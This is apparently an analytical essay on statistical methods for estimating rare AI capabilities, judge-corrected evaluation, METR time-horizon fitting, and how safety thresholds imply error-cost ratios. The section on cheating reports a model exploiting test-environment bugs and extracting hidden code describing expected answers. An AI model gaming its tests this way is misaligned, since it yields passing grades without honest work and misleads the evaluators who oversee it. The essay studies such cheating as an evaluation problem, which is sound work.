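Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent has a 10% chance of completing each, so its chance of completing the task is 1 in 10,000. In 400 full attempts, an evaluator has only a 4% chance of seeing a success. If the evaluator instead makes 100 attempts at each milestone, about ten will succeed at each. Multiplying the four success rates gives an estimate with a standard error of about 64% of the true value, compared with 500% for the 400 full attempts. Højmark and colleagues prove that the variance of this product is never higher than that of the success rate from full attempts, when the number of attempts at each milestone equals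 the number of full attempts.

But the product only covers successes that pass through every milestone in the planned order. In a crossword, for example, an agent can fill in the words in many orders. If an agent solves a task by the planned route 10% of the time and by other routes 20% of the time, its true success rate is 30%, but the estimate approaches 10% as the evaluator makes more attempts.

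Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks, most of them from the GAIA benchmark. They used GPT-4o for most tasks and GPT-3.5-turbo for some easier ones. They ran the agents 100 times from start to finish to find the success rate, and 100 times on each milestone. When a run counted as a success only if the agent also submitted the right answer at every milestone in order, the measured success rate was outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval for one task. When only the final answer counted, the measured rate was outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it. They had chosen tasks whose steps depend on each other, which should have favoured the method.

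The other method, *expert best-of-N*, is for tasks that an agent can't solve even with milestones. At each step the agent generates N possible continuations, ordered from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert picks number i₁ at the first step, i₂ at the second and so on up to step k, the estimate is

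P(task) = 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × … × 1/(iₖ(iₖ + 1)).

Picking the first continuation multiplies the estimate by 1/2, the second by 1/6 and the third by 1/12. These factors don't depend on how likely the agent was to make progress without help, although they add up to 1 over all positions, as probabilities would. For a ten-step task, the estimate can't be higher than 1 in 1,024, even for an agent that always succeeds.

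Højmark and colleagues point out that this is importance sampling with the wrong weights. The right weight is the probability that the agent would produce a continuation by itself, divided by the probability that the expert-guided process would select it. If almost any continuation makes progress, this weight should be close to 1, but the formula never gives more than 1/2. In their tests, the estimates were far too low on all tasks and correlated little with the measured success rates.

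These errors are a serious problem for anyone who uses the estimate to decide whether an agent is dangerous. *Expert best-of-N* has low variance, so repeated evaluations could give similar estimates that are all much too low.

### Later work on milestones

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines a result from Phuong and colleagues, who started two Gemini models ten times at each of four milestones in a task called "Implement paper". Every unguided run failed, and from this they calculated an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would have supported an upper bound of about 9%.

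The much lower bound depends on the prepared starting points being like the situations the agent would reach by itself, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* notes that they may not be. The resulting error could go in either direction. For example, a human-written solution to the first milestone may be tidier than the agent's own work, which would make the second milestone easier and the estimate too high. The bound also comes from a Bayesian calculation with uniform priors, so it doesn't guarantee a maximum error rate in every world.

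Højmark and colleagues recommended borrowing better methods from research on rare events in other fields. Parulekar and Liu's splitting method comes from that research. Like the milestone method, it multiplies the success rates of successive stages, but its stages are thresholds on a single score. An activation with a score of zero must exceed every lower threshold, so the method doesn't miss alternative routes. For an agent that writes software or plans an attack, nobody has a comparable score with thresholds that every successful attempt must pass in order.

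### Unreliable automated judges

Evaluators often use another language model to judge a system's answers, because human reviewers are slow and expensive. Suppose a system fails on 10% of its prompts, and the judge flags 80% of the failures and 10% of the good answers. The judge then flags 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17% of all answers, so the raw flag rate is higher than the true failure rate.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to correct this by combining a few human verdicts with many from the judge. PPI++ adjusts the judge's average verdict using the difference between the human and judge verdicts on answers that both have reviewed. *Unconstrained maximum likelihood* estimates the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, choosing the values that make all the verdicts most probable. Shen and colleagues propose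 a constrained version, which uses the human verdicts to find a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates and allows only values within those ranges.

They derive the bias and variance for a simpler case in which the evaluator fixes the judge's error rates in advance. Their formulas are approximations for large samples and small mistakes in the assumed rates. For the judge above, with 20 times as many judge-only verdicts as human ones, the formulas give these typical errors in percentage points.

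| Assumed share of good answers that the judge flags | 100 human verdicts | 1,000 human verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None (estimated from the data) | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10% (correct) | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 11% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 12% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 13% | 3.5 | 3.3 |

With 100 human verdicts, the evaluator does better by fixing the rate than by estimating it from the data, as long as the assumed value is within about 2 points of the truth. With 1,000 verdicts, the evaluator does worse by fixing the rate even if the assumed value is off by only 1 point, because variance shrinks as data accumulate but the bias from a wrong assumption doesn't.

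If the evaluator overestimates how often the judge flags good answers, the estimated failure rate will be too low. Mean squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, but an evaluator who mainly fears missed failures should penalize underestimates more.

Shen and colleagues then tested their constrained method, which uses ranges instead of fixed values. They simulated three cases where the answers fall into two groups that differ in failure rate, the judge's reliability, or both. In all three, the constrained method matched or beat PPI++ and another standard method. A version that estimates each group separately did even better, especially when the judge's reliability differed between groups.

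On two real datasets with human labels, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe answers, the constrained method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly as much as 10% more data would. The version with separate groups reduced it by up to about 23% on the first dataset and by more than 30% on the second when human labels were scarce.

These gains are modest but fairly credible, because the method did well on real data as well as in simulations its inventors designed. However, their theory doesn't fully cover the method, because it uses the same human verdicts both to set the ranges and to estimate the failure rate.

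### From small models to frontier systems

Some of these findings follow from the formulas and apply to any system. *Expert best-of-N* always multiplies the estimate by at most 1/2 per step, and the milestone method always misses successes that bypass the milestones. The milestone method's problem may well be worse for frontier systems, since a more capable agent can probably solve a task in more ways.

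The rankings are much less likely to carry over. Wu and Hilton's best method differed between the 1-layer and 2-layer models, and they suspect that larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. Both rare-output experiments also used independent random tokens as inputs and single tokens as outputs. Developers could easily block a single dangerous token, so they worry more about long answers and sequences of actions. Neither team tested its estimators on those.

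Parulekar and Liu describe work on more realistic cases by Angell and colleagues (2026), who alter a model's activations to make harmful answers more common and then reweight these answers to estimate how often the original model would produce them. This applies importance sampling to whole answers, but for one fixed prompt at a time.

For frontier agents, finding the true value by brute force is often too expensive. Measuring a success rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 30% of that rate takes about 110,000 full attempts. Højmark and colleagues made only 100 attempts per task, so they could test their estimators only on tasks that agents solve fairly often. But evaluators need these methods most for tasks that agents almost never solve.

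The experiment with judges has a different limit. In the main tests on real data, the judge was a much larger model than the one it judged (for example, 8 billion parameters compared with half a billion). There may be no stronger model to judge a frontier system, and human reviewers may also miss its subtler mistakes. The verdicts would then no longer provide the true value.

All these experiments measure how often something happens under a fixed setup. They can show whether an estimator handles chance, rare events or a bad judge, but not whether it corrects for poor elicitation. Burden and colleagues' test with artificial agents came closer to measuring error from poor elicitation, because the designers knew which abilities the agents had. But those agents were far simpler than a frontier model, whose developers don't know in advance what it can do.

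## Choosing between estimators when the truth is unknown

The true time horizon of a frontier system is unknown, but evaluators still have to choose how to estimate it. METR publishes the data and code behind its time horizons, so other researchers can rerun the analysis under different assumptions and see how much the estimates change.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the test works. To find the length of a task, METR pays skilled people to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate. Each AI system attempts each task about six to eight times, and each attempt is a pass or a fail.

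METR assumes that a system's probability of success on a task of length t is

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, h is the system's 50% time horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For each system, METR chooses the h and β that maximise the weighted log-likelihood,

Σ w[S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)].

The sum runs over the tasks, and S is the share of a task's attempts that succeeded. The weight w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the task's family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

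Once METR has h and β, it can read any other horizon off the curve. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and about a tenth if β is 0.6. The curve has only two parameters, so its top and bottom can't move separately. If a system does better on tasks it usually fails, the whole curve gets flatter, and METR warns that this can lower the system's 80% horizon.

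### The regularisation mistake

In March 2026, METR reported that its fit had mistakenly maximised 10 times the log-likelihood minus β², rather than the log-likelihood alone. Statisticians use such a penalty, called *regularisation*, to stop a fit from following noise. Here there was no good reason for it, and it made every curve too flat by pulling the slopes towards zero.

A curve that is too flat biases the 50% horizon upwards for strong systems and downwards for weak ones. Suppose most of the data on a strong system come from tasks of around 1 hour, where it succeeds 80% of the time. The fitted curve has to pass near that point, whatever its slope. With a β of 0.8, the curve falls to 50% at 5.7 hours. With a β of 0.7, it is flatter and reaches 50% only at 7.2 hours. For a weak system that succeeds on 20% of 1-hour tasks, the curve reaches 50% at 10.6 minutes with the steeper slope and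 at 8.3 minutes with the flatter one.

Correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. It had much less effect on systems in the middle of the range, whose data lie on both sides of the horizon.

Failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve in the same way. If the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success, a failure reduces the log-likelihood by 6.9, about ten times as much as a failure on a task with a 50% chance. Fitting a flatter curve reduces this loss. To measure the effect, METR changed all the failures of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

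### Six estimates for one system

METR then tried about ten other curves. Some allow for a small chance of failure even on the easiest tasks, for example by multiplying every predicted probability by 0.995. Others are fitted by minimising squared error, which is less sensitive to surprising failures, and others follow the data without assuming a particular shape. For Opus 4.6, the estimates from reasonable methods varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% one.

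The choice of data mattered as much. About 15% of the tasks are public, so their solutions could have leaked into a system's training data. Leaving these tasks out changed most systems' 50% horizons by no more than 5 to 10%, but reduced Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of this drop came from a handful of public tasks that involve improving the performance of machine-learning code. On two of these, the earlier Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% and 25% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks of this kind. METR therefore suspects that the scores are genuine and that the drop shows how strongly a few tasks can affect a horizon.

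The recorded task lengths are also uncertain. METR calculates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimated lengths are within a factor of 4. METR has likely overestimated the lengths of the tasks recorded as longest, which would make a system that solves them appear to have a longer horizon than it does.

METR estimated the size of this effect with a method called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate):

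1. Add random errors to the recorded lengths, of about the size that they already contain, and refit the curve. Repeat this 200 times, and do the same with larger and smaller errors.
2. Find how the estimated horizon changes, on average, as the errors grow.
3. Extend this trend backwards to the point where the recorded lengths would contain no errors.

For Opus 4.6, doubling the error variance raised the 50% horizon by about 57% on average, so removing the errors lowers it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. But individual simulations ranged from no change to an increase of 150%, and METR thinks the true correction could be from zero to 60%.

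| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes turned into successes | about 9 h |
| Same slope β for all systems | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Public tasks left out | 7 h 11 min |
| Public tasks left out and lengths corrected | 5 h 20 min |

Four curves that gave quite different horizons before the correction give horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes after it. The correction lowered the estimate from the curve with the same slope for all systems by only 6%, compared with 36% for the standard fit. This is a good reason to prefer the same-slope curve if the recorded lengths are as unreliable as METR thinks. The agreement between the corrected estimates is weaker evidence, because all four rely on the same assumptions about the errors.

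Whether an evaluator should switch to a corrected estimate depends on the loss function. Suppose the true value is either 12 hours, the original estimate, or 7 hours 38 minutes, the corrected one. If an underestimate is five times as bad as an overestimate, the evaluator should switch only if the probability that the corrected estimate is right exceeds 5/6. Under a symmetric loss, that probability would only need to exceed 1/2.

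### Why the choice of tasks matters more

METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. To measure it, METR randomly draws task families, tasks and attempts from its data, with replacement, and refits the curve to each sample. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that this *bootstrap* gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The upper end is 13 times the lower, while changing the curve moved the estimate by a factor of 1.5. Every figure in the table above lies inside the interval.

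The upper end is so high because the test has few tasks that Opus 4.6 can't solve. No task is longer than 30 hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

In January 2026, METR revised its test by adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53. Its estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but found that this had a relatively small effect. The new test has 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more, but only 5 of them had measured human times, so the horizons of the strongest systems depend heavily on estimated task lengths.

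METR believes the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution, so the revised test estimates a slightly different quantity. The bootstrap can't measure this change, because it only resamples tasks already in the test. When METR applied its method to a different kind of work, operating a computer by sight, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work also imply much shorter horizons than METR's. A shorter horizon on such work doesn't make METR's figure wrong for its own tasks, but it makes that figure a poor estimate of how well systems handle a company's ordinary work.

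METR updated its test again in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original test, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Longer tasks should make it easier to find an upper limit for strong systems. But results on tasks that need human judgement depend on who does the judging, and adding these tasks again changes the quantity being estimated.

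### Testing the curves on held-out families

METR had no true horizon to compare the curves with, so it measured how well each curve predicted results that were not used to fit it. For example, to predict how GPT-5 would do on a family of tasks about testing hypotheses, METR refitted GPT-5's curve without the model's attempts at those tasks. It then compared the predictions with the actual results, using squared error and log loss. METR repeated this for every system and every family. It left out entire families because tasks in the same family are so similar that results on one would reveal the results on another.

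The logistic curve with a single slope for all systems did best on both measures. Estimating a separate slope for each system adds more error through noise than it removes. METR also tried shrinking the slopes partway towards their average, but predictions kept improving with more shrinkage, and complete shrinkage, which gives every system the same slope, worked better than partial shrinkage.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, confirmed this result and used the common slope as the baseline for two new models, which keep it but drop the assumption that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. The first replaces ln t with a flexible rising curve that all systems share. METR had tried flexible curves without success, probably because it fitted a separate one for each system. The second also gives each task its own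 difficulty, based on the task's length, its family and a random deviation.

The new models showed that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems. So a system whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. The baseline uses a straight line, which can't represent this difference, so its estimates were inaccurate for several older systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

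Nguyen and Fithian also found a way to score a reported horizon without knowing the true one. For a 50% horizon, the penalty is 0.5 for every failure on a task shorter than the reported horizon and 0.5 for every success on a longer one. For an 80% horizon, the penalty is 0.8 for each of those failures and 0.2 for each of those successes. These are threshold losses like those of Ehm and colleagues, with the tasks' lengths as the thresholds. If success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, the expected total penalty is lowest when the reported horizon is the true one.

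The comparison combined four scores (this score at 50% and at 80%, squared error, and log loss) with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both new models had a better average than the baseline on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from older systems with short horizons, so it is weak evidence about which method is best for frontier systems.

### What held-out results can't show

An estimator can predict success rates nearly as well as a perfect forecaster even when its horizon estimate is badly wrong. Suppose a system's true horizon is 24 hours and its β is 0.6, and an estimator gets β right but puts the horizon at 12 hours. Its predicted success rate is then off by at most about 10 percentage points on a task of any length, which adds at most 0.011 to its average squared error. Even a perfect forecaster has an average squared error of 0.25 on tasks with a 50% success rate, so it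 takes a lot of data to notice the difference. But the horizon estimate is one doubling too low, so the estimator's loss is 5 under the loss of 5 per doubling for underestimates.

Held-out tests also give very little weight to the longest tasks. The five tasks of 16 hours or more are about 2% of the test, so an estimator can be completely wrong about them with little effect on its overall score. Errors on 100-hour tasks have no effect, because METR's data contain none. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the same relationship between length and difficulty to hold for longer tasks. The relationship could be as flat in some ranges as it is between 2 and 30 minutes.

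Changing the penalties in Nguyen and Fithian's score doesn't make it a test of caution either. An evaluator who fears underestimates might set a penalty of 5 for every success on a task longer than the reported horizon and 1 for every failure on a shorter one. The report with the lowest expected penalty is then the length at which the success rate falls to 1/6, or 17%. This is a different horizon, and it can be much longer than a cautious estimate of the 50% horizon. To make an estimate of the 50% horizon more cautious, the evaluator has to penalize the error in the horizon itself, which requires knowing the true horizon.

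### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean either the length at which a system has an 80% chance of success on a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it has an 80% chance on a task picked at random. For example, suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a β of about 1.44 (one logit per doubling of task length). Half of all tasks are as hard for it as typical tasks four times as long, and the other half are as easy as typical tasks a quarter as long. Its 80% horizon is 92 minutes for typical tasks but only 44 minutes for tasks picked at random. The 50% horizon is the same in both cases, because at that length the hard tasks lower the average success rate by exactly as much as the easy ones raise it.

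Real tasks vary a lot in how likely a system is to succeed at them. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a system's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, while the baseline model predicts only about 60%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

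Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon by tasks picked at random. Their second model estimates the spread in difficulty and averages over it. METR's simpler curve does something similar without estimating the spread, because it uses every attempt at tasks of each length, easy or hard. An evaluator who wants to know how often a system will complete new tasks should use the random-task definition. Fitting an item response model without averaging over the spread gives an 80% horizon that is too long.

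METR accepts that its 80% horizons are less trustworthy than its 50% horizons. It says the 80% horizons began as an afterthought and that a flexible curve that can only fall as tasks get longer would be better. It had kept the logistic curve because that curve is easy to understand, there were too few tasks to estimate many more parameters, and reproducing its full analysis already takes about 300,000 fits. Nguyen and Fithian share one flexible curve between all systems, which largely addresses the problem of too few tasks.

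### When a system cheats

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR counts a system as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends mostly on how METR scores such attempts.

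| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The lowest and highest figures are more than 4.5 doublings apart. Changing the curve for Opus 4.6 moved its horizon by about 0.6 doublings.

More data of the same kind wouldn't make these three figures agree, because they measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the system completes a task within the rules when it is free to break them. That figure is useful to a company that wants to hand work over to the system and would reject a faked result. Counting cheating as success measures how often the system gets a passing grade by any means. That could matter to someone worried about a system deceiving its overseers, although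 finding a flaw in a test environment may be much easier than doing 270 hours of honest work.

The evaluator may instead want to know what GPT-5.6 Sol could do if it couldn't cheat. Then the cheating attempts are missing data, like the crashed tasks in the earlier example. Discarding them assumes that the system would have done as well on those tasks as on others of the same length. It also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

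If METR detected all the cheating, the scores behind the estimates of 11.3 and 270 hours set lower and upper limits on the system's honest success rate on the tasks in the test. But the estimates need not be limits on its honest horizon, since the estimator can lower the horizon when a system's results improve, as it did when METR removed the failures of Opus 4.6 on easy tasks. To find those limits, the evaluator would have to search for the combinations of passes and fails that give the lowest and highest horizons. A better solution is to fix the flaws in the test environment and run the affected tasks again.

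METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading systems, based on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend. In Bayesian terms, METR relied on a prior and other data because its own test provided so little evidence.

### A proposal for a simulation

We know of no published comparison of these estimators by their risk. The design proposed below has no results yet. It uses simulated systems, whose true horizons are known, and a test with the same weaknesses as METR's.

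1. Define the quantity. Here it is the 50% horizon for tasks picked at random from a stated distribution, when the system follows the rules. In each simulated world, calculate its true value from the success rates of a very large number of tasks.

2. List the worlds. A modest version could combine the settings in this table, which makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 216 worlds.

| What differs between worlds | Settings |
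|---|---|
| True 50% horizon | 1, 4, 16 or 64 hours |
| How difficulty grows with length | steadily, with a flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, or faster above 16 hours |
| Spread of difficulty among tasks of equal length | small or large |
| Errors in recorded lengths | none, as large as METR estimates, or twice as large |
| Undetected cheating on tasks over 4 hours | none, or 10% or 30% of failures recorded as successes |

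3. Simulate 1,000 tests in each world. Each test needs a new draw of 228 tasks in 79 families, because the choice of tasks is such a large source of error. It also needs results for about 20 other systems, since some estimators learn the slope or the shape of the curve from all systems together.

4. Apply every estimator to every simulated test. The candidates should include METR's standard curve, the version with a common slope, both models by Nguyen and Fithian, and the standard curve with the SIMEX correction. Another candidate could run a cross-validation on each simulated test and report the horizon from whichever method wins. Its risk would show how well cross-validation replaces knowledge of the truth. Some flexible curves never fall to 50%, so the researchers also have to decide in advance what such an estimator reports, for example the length of the longest task.

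5. Calculate two losses for each report. The symmetric loss is 1 for each doubling of error in either direction. The asymmetric loss is the one from the three-world example, with 5 for each doubling too low and 1 for each doubling too high.

6. Average the losses over the 1,000 tests. This gives one risk table for each loss, with a row for every world and a column for every estimator. The researchers can then remove any estimator that another one dominates, find each remaining estimator's highest risk, and average the risks under several priors.

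The asymmetric loss unfairly penalizes estimators designed to report a central value. The comparison should therefore also include a cautious version of each estimator, which reports the 5/6 quantile of its bootstrap distribution. Otherwise, the comparison could reward a method just because it happens to overestimate, as happened with QLD and rare outputs.

The computation is manageable. Applying five basic estimators to 216,000 simulated tests requires about 1.1 million estimates, not counting the extra fits for SIMEX, cross-validation and the bootstrap. These fits could multiply the total by several hundred, so a first version might include those methods in only a few worlds. If the losses in a world have a standard deviation of one doubling, 1,000 tests give each risk estimate a standard error of about 0.03 doublings. Comparisons between estimators will usually be more precise, because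 all of them are applied to the same simulated tests and chance variation in those tests affects them similarly.

The choice of worlds could easily decide which estimator wins. For example, an item response estimator will probably do best on data from an item response model. To guard against this, a separate team can design some of the worlds in secret, as Burden and colleagues did with their artificial agents. The researchers should also check that the simulated results resemble METR's real ones. If only 60% of the sets of repeated attempts in a world are unanimous, compared with 83% in the real data, that world's row in the table should get little weight.

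## Where the cost of an error comes from

Most of the examples so far penalize underestimates five times as heavily as overestimates. The right ratio depends on what people do with the estimate and how much harm follows when it is wrong, so no test result can show whether 5 to 1 is correct.

### Who pays for each kind of error

Suppose a developer uses a capability estimate to decide whether a new model needs extra safeguards. A false alarm delays or restricts a harmless model, which mostly hurts the developer and its customers, and they notice within weeks. Most of the harm from a miss falls on other people, such as the victims of a cyberattack, and it may be so rare that nobody has records to estimate it from.

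For example, suppose an unnecessary delay costs the developer 1 unit and its customers another 1, while a miss costs the developer 3 units in lawsuits and lost reputation and costs outsiders 37. If the developer counts only its own costs, the ratio of miss to delay is 3 to 1, and by the threshold rule it should add safeguards when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 25%. If it counts everyone's costs, the ratio is 40 to 2, and it should add safeguards when that probability exceeds about 5%.

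Some misses are also irreversible, because a developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights. The developer can lift a mistaken restriction when further tests show that the model is harmless. Early in testing, the choice is often between releasing now and waiting for one more test. A false alarm then delays the release by only a few weeks, so the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm is much higher than it would be if the alternative were never to release the model.

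False alarms can harm outsiders too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the safeguards on the Astra model will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. If that keeps defenders from finding a flaw, attackers may exploit it.

The harm from either error depends on competitors. A delay hurts a developer more if a rival releases first, and a miss adds less harm if the rival's model can already do the same things. Developers call this added harm *marginal risk*, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that they measure it from different baselines. For its biological weapons threshold, for example, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. A developer that compared each model with its rivals' latest models could find that every release adds little risk, even if the releases together add a lot.

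### The costs that a safety rule implies

These costs are hard to measure, but we could try to infer them from the rules developers already follow. A developer that acts whenever the probability of a dangerous capability exceeds p treats a miss as (1 − p)/p times as costly as a false alarm. That ratio is 99 to 1 if p is 1%, 19 to 1 if p is 5%, and 1 to 1 if p is 50%.

A single decision reveals less than a rule does about how bad someone thinks each error is. Someone who acts at a probability of 20% must think a miss is at least 4 times as bad as a false alarm, but could think it is 1,000 times as bad. If they don't act at 20%, they must think it is at most 4 times as bad.

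In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company had no "definitive evidence" of this and calls the decision precautionary. OpenAI used the same wording for GPT-5. If "definitive" means a probability of at least 95%, OpenAI acted at a probability below 95%. This shows only that OpenAI considered a miss at least one nineteenth as bad as a false alarm, which almost nobody would dispute.

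Other statements suggest a far higher ratio but don't give a number. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without safeguards. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises the decision as a model for other developers.

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra has reached the "Critical" level. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" covers any probability above zero, so the implied ratio has no upper limit. But tests can never rule out a capability completely, so OpenAI would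 have had to treat earlier models the same way. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical, so it must be using an unstated probability threshold above zero.

Two probabilities from OpenAI would have been enough to bound its ratio, but it published neither. If it had put the probability at 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 20% for Astra, for example, the ratio would have to lie between 4 and 49. By September, OpenAI had more evidence and concluded that Astra does meet the Critical threshold. In its view, then, the August decision was not a false alarm, but one correct alarm doesn't determine the ratio.

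There may be no single ratio, because a developer can take several measures with different costs. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development, monitored all of its work as an agent, and paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Suppose monitoring costs 1 unit and would prevent 200 units of harm if the capability is real, while a pause costs 20 and would prevent 400. Considered separately, monitoring is worthwhile if the probability that the capability is real is above 0.5%, and the pause if it is above 5%.

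Anthropic's findings raise a different problem, which Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) explain in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, again as a precaution. It later found that Claude Opus 4.7 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns weapons that could cause far worse catastrophes than past ones. But it also wrote that, on a very literal reading, Opus 4.7 and many other models already give the "significant help" that the higher threshold describes. It added that this reading misses the risk it cares about and that it would probably revise the wording. We can't infer a cost from the probability of crossing a threshold until we know what counts as crossing it.

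Some companies have no written rule for how to respond to a given test result. In a simulated attack on a company's network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classed its model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so its model's result triggered no commitment. This doesn't show that Anthropic considers missing a dangerous capability a minor error, since a company can restrict a model without a written rule.

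### Money, limits, experts and laws

One way to set the cost of a miss is to value the harm in money. For each of ten kinds of cyberattack, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per success. They do this with and without AI, then add up the differences. For a model like Mythos Preview, available to anyone through a public interface, they estimate USD 67.9 billion of extra harm per year. They compare this with a reference level of USD 1 billion, taken from California's AI safety law, SB-53.

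Their own criticisms of the estimate are severe:

- All the figures scale with an estimate of USD 500 billion for the world's yearly losses from cybercrime, and the plausible range for that estimate is 100 billion to 1 trillion.
- They chose the numbers for the ten kinds of attack so that the total would match this estimate.
- The model ignores AI's benefits for defence. About 73% of the extra harm comes from phishing and other simple attacks, against which they think defensive AI is most mature. If it cancelled three quarters of that part, the total would fall to USD 30.7 billion.
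- The USD 1 billion in the law refers to a single incident, while their figure adds up many small ones over a year.

They still conclude that public access exceeds the reference level, because it does so for every cybercrime estimate in the range. That may justify concern, but a cost ratio also requires the cost of a false alarm. Suppose unnecessary restrictions would cost USD 2 billion a year, and justified ones would prevent all the extra harm. The ratio is then about 34 to 1, and the developer should act above a probability of 3%. The threshold rises to 25% with the lowest cybercrime estimate and the strong defence, and falls to 1.5% with the highest estimate and no defence.

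A second way is to set a limit on risk, stating how likely and how severe a harm a company will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) discusses such limits, drawing on other industries. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, as a proxy for risk. A limit on risk can be converted into a limit on the probability that a model has a dangerous capability. Suppose society tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a certain disaster, and an unsafeguarded model with the capability would have a 1 in 200 chance per year of causing it. The developer then needs safeguards if the probability of the capability exceeds 2%, which implies a ratio of 49 to 1.

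Such a limit doesn't require anyone to put a price on lives. It also doesn't depend on the cost of false alarms, so the 2% would stay the same if the safeguards became ten times as expensive. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves. AI developers have no comparable records for the 1 in 200 figure, so they would struggle to show they are within the limit.

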